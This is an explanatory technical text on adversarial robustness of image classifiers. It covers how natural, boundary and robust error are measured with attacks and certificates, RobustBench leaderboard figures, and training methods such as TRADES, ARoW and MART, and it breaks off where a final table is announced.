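An integral gives the boundary error of a linear classifier on Gaussian data. A deep network has no such formula, so researchers estimate its boundary and robust errors by attacking test points. They first run the network on the unaltered test set, and the fraction it misclassifies is the natural error. They then attack each point the network classified correctly. The boundary error is the fraction of the whole test set for which the attack makes a correct prediction wrong. The robust error is the sum of the natural and boundary errors.

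### Both errors from one run

Croce and colleagues show the output of such a run in the documentation for their RobustBench software. They attack a defended network, listed as Carmon2019, on 50 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network labels 46 of the images correctly. A first attack causes it to mislabel 19 of those 46, and a second attack causes it to mislabel one of the remaining 27.

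| | Images | Percent of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack (natural error) | 4 | 8 |
| Made wrong by the attack (boundary error) | 20 | 40 |
| Total wrong (robust error) | 24 | 48 |
| Still right (robust accuracy) | 26 | 52 |

Both attacks in this run are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how each pixel value affects the network's loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the true label. It moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The two attacks use different loss functions.

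Both attacks skip the 4 images that the network misclassified before any attack. These images count towards robust error anyway, so skipping them doesn't change it and saves computing time, since making a single adversarial image can take dozens of passes through the network. For the same reason, the second attack skips the 19 images on which the first attack succeeded.

Subtracting the robust accuracy in the printout from the natural accuracy gives a boundary error of 92 − 52 = 40 percent. This works for any published pair of accuracies measured on the same images. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the same network has a natural accuracy of 89.69 percent and a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent, so its boundary error is 30.16 percent. The estimate from 50 images was about ten points too high, even though that run used only part of the full attack. An estimate from so few images has a standard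 error of about seven points, compared with half a point for the full test set.

Another method is to estimate each point's distance to the decision boundary and count the correctly classified points closer than ε. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, did this with an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They compared the share of points that were correctly classified and further away than 8/255 with robust accuracy from a standard attack. On average, the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points for their CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.48 for those trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With this method, one set of distances gives the boundary error at every budget.

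The same researchers also tested the gap between the network's two highest scores as a substitute for the distance. The gap takes much less computation, only a single pass through the network. For most of their networks, including one listed as Wang2023, points with a small gap were also close to the boundary. On Wang2023, a cutoff on the gap that caught 95 percent of the vulnerable points also flagged about 18 percent of the safe ones. On a network listed as Xu2023, the corresponding cutoff flagged 83 percent of the safe points. The gap is therefore useful only after someone has checked it against an attack on the same network.

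### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from certificates

A successful attack proves that a point is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured boundary error and robust error are therefore lower bounds on the errors that an ideal adversary could cause. Natural error is exact for the test set because measuring it doesn't involve a search, so the only uncertainty is how well the test set represents other data.

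Croce and colleagues also ran a simpler PGD attack on the 50 images, and the network classified 58 percent of them correctly, compared with 52 percent under the stronger attack. That gives a robust error of 42 percent and a boundary error of 34 percent, assuming that the 4 images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, which is likely because the attack pushes images away from their true labels. Both errors are six points lower than with the stronger attack, which is a larger share of the boundary error (15 percent of 40) than of the robust error (12.5 percent of 48).

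A weak attack understates boundary error by a larger proportion than robust error, especially when the network's natural error is high. Suppose the natural error is 30 percent, the true boundary error is 10 percent, and the attack misses half of the vulnerable points. This halves the measured boundary error to 5 percent but lowers the measured robust error only from 40 to 35 percent. A small boundary error for an inaccurate network is therefore a reason to check whether the attack was too weak.

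An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the network's prediction for a given input. The simplest kind uses the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose someone can prove that a perturbation of size d changes this gap by at most L × d. The label can't switch until the gap closes, so

distance to the boundary ≥ gap / L

If the gap is 0.6 and L is 10, the boundary is at least 0.06 away, and the prediction is safe at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. If the gap is 0.2, the boundary is at least 0.02 away, so the adversary might be able to reach it. For a deep network, the provable value of L is often much larger than the true sensitivity around a particular input, so many safe points get no certificate.

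The share of points that are classified correctly but have no certificate is an upper bound on boundary error, and adding natural error gives an upper bound on robust error. In the example with 100 test points, suppose an attack breaks 17 of the 20 changeable correct points, and a certificate covers 60 of the 70 stable ones. Boundary error must be between 17 and 30 percent, and robust error between 27 and 40 percent. Both ranges are 13 percentage points wide because 13 of the correct points are neither broken by the attack nor certified.

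### AutoAttack and what it can miss

Researchers who choose the attack on their own defence may choose one that is too weak. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. The model fails on a point if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The leaderboard also restricts which defences it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, behave the same way each time it runs, and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Such a defence would lower the measured boundary error while leaving the true boundary error nearly unchanged.

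AutoAttack can miss some of a model's vulnerable points. RobustBench lists the robust accuracy of the MixedNUTS model as 70.08 percent under AutoAttack and 69.71 percent under an attack adapted to the model. The model's natural accuracy is 95.19 percent, so its measured boundary error rises from 25.11 to 25.48 percent under the adapted attack.

The discrepancy is larger for MeanSparse. Bunzel names it as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10 percent, probably because they use the lowest figure that any attack has achieved, as they do for MixedNUTS. The difference of 2.18 percentage points raises the model's boundary error by about 12 percent and its robust error by about 9 percent, and moves it from first place to second.

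Tests that save computing time can also give different figures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three attacks and a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured robust accuracy. The choice of images may matter just as much, because a sample of 2,500 has a standard error of nearly a percentage point, and a fixed sample that happens to be easy raises every model's score.

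### Reporting conventions

RobustBench reports robust accuracy, while many papers on attacks report the attack success rate, which is boundary error divided by natural accuracy. A reader can convert either figure into the other only if they know the natural accuracy.

Two papers can seem to contradict each other when they use different measures of robustness. Suppose both test MixedNUTS, which has a natural accuracy of 95.19 percent, and a network listed as Gowal2021, which has a natural accuracy of 88.74 percent. One paper reports robust accuracies of 69.7 percent for MixedNUTS and 66.1 percent for Gowal2021, and concludes that MixedNUTS is more robust. The other reports attack success rates of 26.8 and 25.5 percent, and concludes that Gowal2021 is more robust. The measurements agree, since 95.19 × (1 − 0.268) = 69.7 and 88.74 × (1 − 0.255) = 66.1. The rankings differ because Gowal2021 loses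 a smaller share of its correct predictions under attack but has fewer correct predictions to begin with.

Subtracting an attack success rate from 100 gives robust accuracy only if the rate also counts ordinary errors. For MixedNUTS, whose rate excludes them, the subtraction gives 73.2 percent, which is 3.5 points too high. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a web page that collects benchmark results, includes them. It defines the attack success rate as 100 minus robust accuracy and gives 29.3 percent for the larger of two networks listed as Wang2023. The rate is 24.2 percent among the points that this network classified correctly before the attack.

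Wang and colleagues summarise each model by the mean of its natural accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This mean equals 1 − natural error − ½ × boundary error, which is the accuracy that a user would see if an adversary attacked a random half of the inputs. It therefore gives an ordinary error twice the weight of an error caused by the adversary. Their results for two training methods on CIFAR-100 show why the components are still worth reporting:

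| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 54.10 | 25.16 | 39.63 | 28.94 |
| SOVR | 52.10 | 24.30 | 38.20 | 27.80 |

AWP has higher natural and robust accuracy than SOVR, but it also has higher boundary error. The boundary errors differ by only 1.14 points, and SOVR's natural accuracy alone has an uncertainty of 0.8, so their order could change in another set of training runs.

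### The leading models in 2026

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the table that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, as of 22 May 2026. The budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and all figures are percentages. The last two columns follow from the two accuracies.

| Model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024 (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 | 26.29 |
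| Wang2023 (WideResNet-70-16) | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 | 29.31 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 25.48 | 30.29 |
| Gowal2021 (WideResNet-70-16) | 88.74 | 66.10 | 22.64 | 33.90 |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 94.78 | 100.00 |

Bartoldson2024 has the highest robust accuracy in the table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranks it first on CIFAR-10. According to Bunzel, the 98 models on this part of the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so newer defences that nobody has submitted could be better.

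The best and worst of these five models are the same under both measures, but the order of MixedNUTS and Gowal2021 is reversed. MixedNUTS's boundary error is 2.84 points higher than Gowal2021's, but its natural error is 6.45 points lower, so its robust error is lower. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, which helps explain its high natural accuracy. With 10,000 test images, the 2.84-point difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

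Among the first twelve models in the full table, the same five lead on both measures, in the same order. Ranking by boundary error instead of robust error would move Gowal2021 from twelfth to sixth and MixedNUTS from sixth to tenth. Further down, Kang2021 and Rebuffi2021 have the same robust accuracy, 64.20 percent. Kang2021 has a natural error of 6.27 percent and a boundary error of 29.53 percent, while Rebuffi2021 has 11.46 and 24.34 percent. Kang2021 is the better choice for a user who expects few attacks because its natural error is lower.

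The undefended network has a lower natural error than the leader, but AutoAttack turns all of its correct predictions into wrong ones, so its boundary error equals its natural accuracy.

ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for it. The table below shows the top-ranked downloadable model on the same date, two older defended networks, and an undefended one.

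| Model | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR (Swin-L) | 78.62 | 59.68 | 18.94 | 40.32 |
| Mo2022 (Swin-B) | 74.66 | 38.30 | 36.36 | 61.70 |
| Salman2020 (ResNet-18) | 52.92 | 25.32 | 27.60 | 74.68 |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 | 76.52 | 100.00 |

Salman2020 has a boundary error almost nine points below Mo2022's, although it classifies far fewer images correctly with or without an attack. Natural error makes up 21.38 points of MIMIR's robust error, which is more than half, but only about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 leader's. Eliminating MIMIR's boundary error without changing its natural error would therefore remove less than half of its errors under attack.

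Comparing averages across datasets is riskier because each dataset's average covers different models. From the mean accuracies that Bunzel reports, the average boundary error at the same budget is 34.1 percent for the CIFAR-10 models and 34.5 percent for the CIFAR-100 models, as if having ten times as many classes added only ordinary errors. But the larger Wang2023 network, which has a version for each dataset, has a boundary error of 22.56 percent on CIFAR-10 and 32.56 percent on CIFAR-100.

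Bunzel's main concern is that defended networks usually have lower natural accuracy than undefended ones, and neither measure shows this loss separately. Papers seldom report its size. On CIFAR-10, the natural accuracy of defended networks is on average 7.6 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture. Boundary error excludes this loss, while robust error combines it with mistakes that an undefended network would also make.

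### Results by class

A figure for the whole test set can hide large differences between classes. Robust error also equals natural error plus boundary error within each class, so the same run gives both errors for every class. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst perturbed version of each training image. They attacked the networks with PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table gives each error as a percentage of the images in that class, with boundary error calculated as robust error minus natural error.

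| Class | Ordinary training: natural error | Ordinary training: boundary error | Adversarial training: natural error | Adversarial training: boundary error | Adversarial training: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 88.7 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 90.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 96.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 98.2 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 34.3 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, slightly different figures for cats imply a boundary error of 49.6 percent.)

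After ordinary training, robust error is 100 percent in every class. Boundary error is lowest for cats, but only because the network misclassifies them most often without an attack. After adversarial training, cats have the highest error on all three measures. Their robust error is 48.4 points higher than that of cars. Natural error, which is measured without an attack, accounts for more than half of that difference (28.7 points), and boundary error accounts for the other 19.7.

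Xu and colleagues want to reduce both kinds of inequality. Because giving a class's robust error more weight in training also gives its natural error more weight, they treat natural error and boundary error separately. Their measurements predate the current leaders. They also use an attack weaker than AutoAttack, so the adversarially trained network's true boundary errors could be higher.

### Fairness between groups

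In 2022, Tran and colleagues studied the reverse problem of how pushing a classifier towards equal error rates during training affects its robustness. They explain the effect with almost the same simple model that Xu and colleagues used. Each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed, but one is more spread out, and the classifier predicts that class for any number above a threshold.

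The table below shows the errors, in percent, that their formulas give for a narrow class centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a wide class centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 2, when the budget is 0.25. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Aim of the threshold | Threshold | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal natural error in both classes | −0.33 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 31.6 |
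| Lowest natural error | 0.24 | 23.0 | 5.1 | 28.0 |
| Lowest robust error | 0.44 | 23.2 | 4.5 | 27.8 |

The classifier misclassifies 35 percent of the wide class and 11 percent of the narrow one when its threshold minimises natural error. Equalising these rates requires moving the threshold towards the narrow class, where the inputs are denser. This puts more inputs within the adversary's reach, so boundary error rises. Minimising robust error moves the threshold the other way, which puts even more of the wide class on the wrong side. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for why adversarial training harms the harder classes.

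Classes with equal natural errors can still differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. With the first threshold, the classifier misclassifies 25.2 percent of each class before an attack. The adversary can make it misclassify another 8.6 percent of the narrow class, but only another 4.2 percent of the wide one.

Tran and colleagues found a similar effect in deep networks. They trained networks to predict ethnicity from face photographs, a task they call flawed and ethically troubling, and penalized unequal error rates between groups. These networks had higher natural errors than networks trained without the penalty, and their boundary errors were up to 9 percent larger.

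They also report a sharp fall in the average distance to the boundary, but they used the gap between the network's two highest output probabilities as a proxy for that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a similar gap tracks the distance well in most, but not all, networks trained to resist attacks, and most of the networks in the fairness experiments had no such training. The increase in boundary error is better supported because it comes from attacks on the networks.

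## Training that lowers boundary error, and what happens to robust error

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, so training that lowers boundary error still raises robust error if natural error rises by more. Some training methods aim to reduce the sum, and others treat the two parts separately.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Training methods minimise a surrogate loss instead of minimising these errors directly. The errors are counts of mistakes, and a tiny change to a network's weights usually changes no predictions, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A surrogate loss is a smoother quantity that is large when predictions are wrong. One example for two classes is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), where a is the score multiplied by the true label. It is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so its average is never below the natural error.

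Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average of

max φ(f(x′)y)

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within the budget of x. In practice, the researcher attacks each training image, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image, and repeats. This targets robust error directly, because the loss is at least 1 whenever some permitted perturbation gives a wrong prediction. It doesn't distinguish a point that was wrong from the start from one that the adversary made wrong.

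### How TRADES works

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on their split of robust error, minimises the average of a sum:

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)

The left-hand term is the surrogate loss on the unperturbed input and stands in for natural error. The right-hand term is a penalty that stands in for boundary error. It compares the scores at x and x′ and is large when they have opposite signs. A smaller λ, or a larger 1/λ, strengthens the penalty and so puts more weight on keeping predictions stable.

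For more than two classes, the penalty measures how far the predicted probabilities at x′ differ from those at x, and 1/λ multiplies it. Each training step on CIFAR-10 then goes as follows:

1. Add a very small amount of random noise to each image. Without it the attack couldn't start, because the predictions at x and x′ would be identical and the gradient would be zero.
2. Take ten PGD steps that increase the difference between the two predictions, with a budget of 0.031.
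3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the original image plus 1/λ times the difference that the attack found.

TRADES uses the true label only in the loss on the original image, not in the attack or the penalty, so it also stabilises wrong predictions. The invented example below shows this effect for the hinge loss with λ = 1. The true label is +1, and the adversary can move the score by up to 2.5 in either direction.

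| | Score | Loss without attack | TRADES penalty | TRADES total | Adversarial training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, near the boundary | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, near the boundary | −2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong, further away | −3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6.5 |

The penalty is the same for scores of 2 and −2. Moving the misclassified point from −2 to −3 reduces the TRADES total from 5 to 4, although it makes the prediction more firmly wrong. Under ordinary adversarial training, the same move increases the loss. A score of +3 would reduce the TRADES total to zero, but training moves in small steps, and a small step from −2 towards zero slightly increases the total.

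In the example with 100 test points, this would turn some of the 6 wrong and changeable points into wrong and stable ones. Boundary susceptibility would fall, while natural error, boundary error and robust error would stay the same. In a real network, the predictions for all points depend on the same weights, so the effect on any one point is less predictable.

Zhang and colleagues point out that because the penalty ignores the label, it can be computed on unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

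### The bound behind the penalty

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with an upper bound on how far robust error can exceed the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. The bound applies to classification with two classes, and its derivation has four steps.

1. Write robust error as natural error plus boundary error, and subtract the lowest achievable natural error from both sides. This leaves the classifier's excess natural error plus its boundary error.
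2. Replace the excess natural error with a function of the excess surrogate loss, which is the average loss minus its lowest achievable value. This works for any classification-calibrated loss, meaning one for which predicting the less probable label always costs more than the best possible prediction. For the hinge loss, excess natural error is at most the excess loss itself.
3. Replace boundary error with boundary susceptibility, which is never smaller.
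4. Replace that share with the average penalty. If the prediction changes within the budget, then f(x)f(x′) is negative for some x′, and the penalty is at least 1.

For the hinge loss, the result is

robust error − lowest natural error ≤ excess loss + average penalty

Dividing f(x)f(x′) by a positive λ doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive λ and can't be used to choose among them.

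Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound of this form holds for all data and all classifiers. For any gap between robust error and the lowest natural error, they construct a case in which the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. The data in this case contain only two distinct inputs, and the classifier gives both a negative score. The classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and shrinking λ makes the penalty arbitrarily small. The proof therefore doesn't show that the penalty is close to boundary error for a network with substantial boundary error.

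They also checked the bound on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides differed by about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the bound is tight. But the robust error was only about 0.6 percent, so the bound was roughly twice the actual error.

### What a heavier penalty costs

Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of 1/λ and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The first three columns below come from their results, and the last two follow by subtraction. All figures except 1/λ are percentages.

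| 1/λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 | 73.47 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 | 62.29 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 | 58.50 |
| 0.6 | 87.50 | 43.37 | 44.13 | 56.63 |
| 0.8 | 87.11 | 44.17 | 42.94 | 55.83 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 | 55.32 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 | 51.78 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 | 50.33 |
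| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 | 49.75 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 | 49.36 |

Boundary error and robust error both fall all the way down the table, but robust error falls more slowly because natural error rises. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 12.93 points of boundary error and adds 1.75 points of natural error, or about 0.14 points added for each point removed. This ratio is 0.34 between 1 and 2, 0.49 between 2 and 3, 0.61 between 3 and 4, and 0.75 between 4 and 5. Robust error stops falling when the ratio reaches 1.

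On CIFAR-10 the sweep ends just before that happens. Between the last two settings, boundary error falls by 1.57 points and robust error by only 0.39. The 0.39-point drop is about as large as the uncertainty, since the reported margins on the two robust accuracies are 0.19 and 0.33. On handwritten digits, where the sweep used a budget of 0.1, the heavier penalty in the last setting changed neither boundary error nor robust error. Natural accuracy stayed at 99.16 percent and robust accuracy at 95.65 percent.

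A large enough penalty must eventually make robust error worse. In the striped example, Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES approaches the always-positive classifier as λ goes to zero. The CIFAR-10 equivalent labels every image "frog" and has a robust error of 90 percent, compared with 49.36 percent at the end of the sweep.

Robust error keeps falling after 1/λ passes 1. This is possible because TRADES minimises surrogates on the training images, so 1/λ isn't the same as a weight on boundary error itself. If training could minimise natural error plus w times boundary error exactly, w = 1 would by definition give the lowest possible robust error, and a larger w could lower boundary error further but not robust error. With TRADES, a designer has to find the best value of 1/λ by measuring robust error on images held out from training.

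### TRADES against ordinary adversarial training

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network, again with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack. The table also includes results from *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023), which trained a network of the same design with each method and tested both with AutoAttack.

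| Comparison | Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial training | 12.70 | 40.26 | 52.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TRADES (1/λ = 6) | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 |
| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial training | 12.98 | 33.04 | 46.02 |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES | 14.14 | 31.55 | 45.69 |

In both comparisons TRADES has a higher natural error and a lower boundary error, as expected, because it penalises unstable predictions separately. But its advantage in robust error shrinks from nearly ten points in the earlier comparison to a third of a point in the later one. Most of the change probably comes from better settings for ordinary adversarial training. The robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training against 20 steps of PGD rose from 47.04 percent to 57.50 percent, slightly above the 56.79 percent for TRADES in the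 later comparison. The evidence that TRADES lowers boundary error is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers robust error.

### Choosing which points to penalise

If the TRADES penalty spends some of its effort on misclassified points, an obvious improvement is to direct it elsewhere. Yang and colleagues do this with a different upper bound:

robust error ≤ natural error + Pr[ h(X) ≠ h(Z) and p(Y|Z) < ½ ]

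Here Z is a perturbed input that changes the prediction if any permitted perturbation can, and p(Y|Z) is the probability that the network assigns to the true label Y given Z.

With two classes, the extra condition restores the correctness requirement that TRADES drops. A point counts if an attack changes a correct prediction, because the true label's probability falls below one half, but not if the attack changes a wrong prediction, because the new prediction is correct. The probability on the right is then the boundary error, and the bound equals the robust error. With more classes, an attack can replace one wrong label with another. Such a point counts in both the natural error and the added term, so the bound can exceed the robust error.

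Their training method, ARoW, replaces this condition with a smooth factor. It multiplies the penalty on each training image by 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label after the attack. The factor is therefore largest for the images with the lowest p.

MART, a method from 2020, uses a similar factor but computes it from the probability before the attack. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph a 0.9 probability of being a cat, and an attack reduces it to 0.2. MART multiplies the penalty by 0.1 and ARoW multiplies it by 1.6. If the network instead misclassifies the original photograph and gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, MART's factor is 0.9. MART thus concentrates its penalty on images the network already misclassifies, and it relies on a second term, an adversarial training loss on the attacked image, to protect those it classifies correctly.

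Yang and colleagues also tested two methods that treat points near the boundary in opposite ways. GAIR-AT gives them more weight in adversarial training. HAT adds training examples to TRADES that keep the boundary from moving too far from the data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack for these four methods and the two above, in percent. The errors are calculated from accuracies averaged over three training runs.

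| Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | 12.35 | 32.50 | 44.85 |
| HAT | 13.02 | 32.35 | 45.37 |
| TRADES | 14.14 | 31.55 | 45.69 |
| Adversarial training | 12.98 | 33.04 | 46.02 |
| MART | 16.83 | 31.33 | 48.16 |
| GAIR-AT | 14.56 | 39.03 | 53.59 |

MART has the lowest boundary error of the six methods and the second-highest robust error. ARoW has the lowest robust error, although three of the other methods have lower boundary errors. It beats TRADES because its natural error is 1.79 points lower, which more than offsets a boundary error that is 0.95 points higher. Among the top three methods, the order by boundary error is the reverse of the order by robust error.

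This is surprising, because Yang and colleagues designed ARoW to protect the points that an attack damages most. They also changed the loss on unperturbed images to discourage overconfident predictions, which may explain part of the gain in natural accuracy. MART's boundary error is only 0.22 points lower than TRADES's, a difference within the uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, MART again has the lowest boundary error, at 30.08 percent, but its robust error is the second lowest, after ARoW's.

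GAIR-AT did much better against a weaker attack, 20 steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 67.27 percent, nine points above any other method in the comparison, and its boundary error was 18.17 percent. AutoAttack more than doubled that boundary error. Giving extra weight to points near the boundary seems to have made the network harder to attack with PGD without making it much more robust.

### Weaker perturbations for the closest points

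*Robust Alignment* (2026) tests the role of those points more directly. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, except that they left misclassified images unperturbed. Boundary samples are the correctly classified images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make the network misclassify. In separate runs, they reduced the perturbations on these samples from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero. They did the same for the images further from the boundary.

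Reducing the perturbations on boundary samples hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved its natural accuracy. Reducing them on images further from the boundary badly damaged robustness. Adversarial training therefore seems to get most of its benefit from images that the network already classifies correctly by some margin. A shortage of boundary samples can't fully explain this, because changing their perturbations did affect natural accuracy.

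If natural accuracy rises by two points and robust accuracy stays the same, boundary error rises by two points, so boundary error alone would make the improvement look like a loss.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between inputs and the network's internal representations of them. They argue that full-strength perturbations of boundary samples contain no pattern that the network can learn, and therefore only make the boundary more complicated. A simpler explanation is that a network that can barely classify an image correctly under a perturbation of 0.8/255 is unlikely to withstand one of 8/255, and training it to do so lowers its accuracy elsewhere. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

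Their own training method keeps the weaker perturbation for boundary samples and adds a consistency penalty. It attacks two altered copies of an image, such as different crops, and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blend should match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This allows the network's internal response to change gradually as a perturbation grows, provided the final label doesn't change.

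### When training data are scarce

In all these comparisons, adversarial training at least gave a lower robust error than ordinary training would have. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, show that it can give a higher one when there are few training points and the attack removes information about the class.

The proof is for a linear classifier. One input value carries the signal, which is r/2 for positive points and −r/2 for negative ones. The other d − 1 values are random noise with standard deviation 1. The number of training points n is smaller than d − 1. The adversary can change only the signal, by less than r/2, so the true label never changes. The classifier is the one with the widest margin on the training points, which gradient descent on a common loss eventually finds.

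There are so many noise values and so few training points that the noise alone can separate the training data. Let γ be the widest margin the noise alone allows. The classifier combines signal and noise in the ratio r to 2γ. Adversarial training with a budget of ε_tr is equivalent to moving every training point ε_tr towards the true boundary and refitting the classifier. This weakens the signal but leaves the noise unchanged, so the ratio becomes (r − 2ε_tr) to 2γ and the classifier relies less on the signal, the only value that predicts the label.

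Clarysse and colleagues derive exact formulas for a given γ. Write k = (r − 2ε_tr)/(2γ), and let ε be the adversary's budget at test time. Then

natural error = Φ(−kr/2)

robust error = Φ(−k(r/2 − ε))

boundary susceptibility = Φ(−k(r/2 − ε)) − Φ(−k(r/2 + ε))

Increasing ε_tr makes k smaller, which raises both natural error and robust error. The effect on boundary error depends on the parameter values. The table below is a new calculation with these formulas for one of their experimental settings, with r = 6, ε = 2.5, 1,000 input values and 50 training points. It assumes γ = 4.47, the middle of the range they prove for it. Errors are in percent.

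| Training budget (ε_tr) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Boundary susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 25.1 | 20.4 | 45.5 | 34.6 |
| 2.5 | 36.9 | 10.9 | 47.8 | 20.8 |

(One row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Training with the adversary's budget cuts boundary error by more than two thirds, but natural error rises by more than boundary error falls, so robust error ends up about 11 points higher than with ordinary training. Boundary error falls mainly because the classifier gets more points wrong even without an attack.

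Adversarial training can raise boundary error in this setting. With a stronger signal (r = 12) and both budgets equal to 4, the same formulas give a boundary error of about 0.4 percent after ordinary training and 18 percent after adversarial training. Robust error rises by about the same amount because natural error stays below 0.5 percent.

Clarysse and colleagues explain their results by splitting robust error into "standard error", which is natural error, and "susceptibility". Their definition of susceptibility counts all changed predictions, including those that were already wrong, so it is boundary susceptibility, not boundary error. Adding it to natural error therefore gives an upper bound on robust error. In the last row of the table, that bound is 57.7 percent, while the robust error is 47.8 percent.

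In the published version of their paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) add that robust error in the linear setting is at least the natural error plus half the susceptibility, because the model correctly classifies at least half of the inputs within the adversary's reach. In the last row, this lower limit is 47.3 percent, very close to the robust error.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image networks. One of their datasets consists of photographs of water birds and land birds, cut out and pasted onto random backgrounds. The adversary can brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on only 20 of these pictures. Adversarial training lowered susceptibility slightly but raised natural error by much more, so robust error increased.

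Stopping training when robust error on held-out images was lowest reduced the difference but did not remove it. The average robust error was then 33.5 percent with adversarial training and 29.1 percent with ordinary training. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error. The paper reports a similar reversal on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the adversary covers a 2 by 2 square of the image with black. Searching more thoroughly for the most damaging square during training raised the final robust error.

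These attacks target the object that identifies the class, unlike the small pixel changes on the RobustBench leaderboard. Clarysse and colleagues call them directed attacks, and their theory covers only this kind. The result shows that a fall in susceptibility isn't enough evidence that a defence worked. It doesn't cast doubt on adversarial training for the large CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier comparisons, which faced a different kind of attack and had 50,000 training images, not 20.

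### Directions that can be defended without losing accuracy

Whether a defence reduces accuracy also depends on what the adversary can change. Tanner and colleagues study this with a linear classifier on Gaussian data, using a version of adversarial training that can protect some input directions more than others. They find that if the adversary concentrates on directions unrelated to the true label, strong enough training reduces boundary error to zero without a loss of accuracy, so robust error equals natural error. If the adversary concentrates on the direction that determines the label, more protection lowers boundary error but raises natural error, and robust error is lowest at some intermediate level of protection.

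A small new calculation shows why. Suppose an input consists of two independent standard normal values: a signal, whose sign is the true label, and an irrelevant value. The classifier's weights have an ℓ2 length of 1, and the adversary can change only one of the two values, by up to 0.5. The table gives the errors in percent for three weights on the signal.

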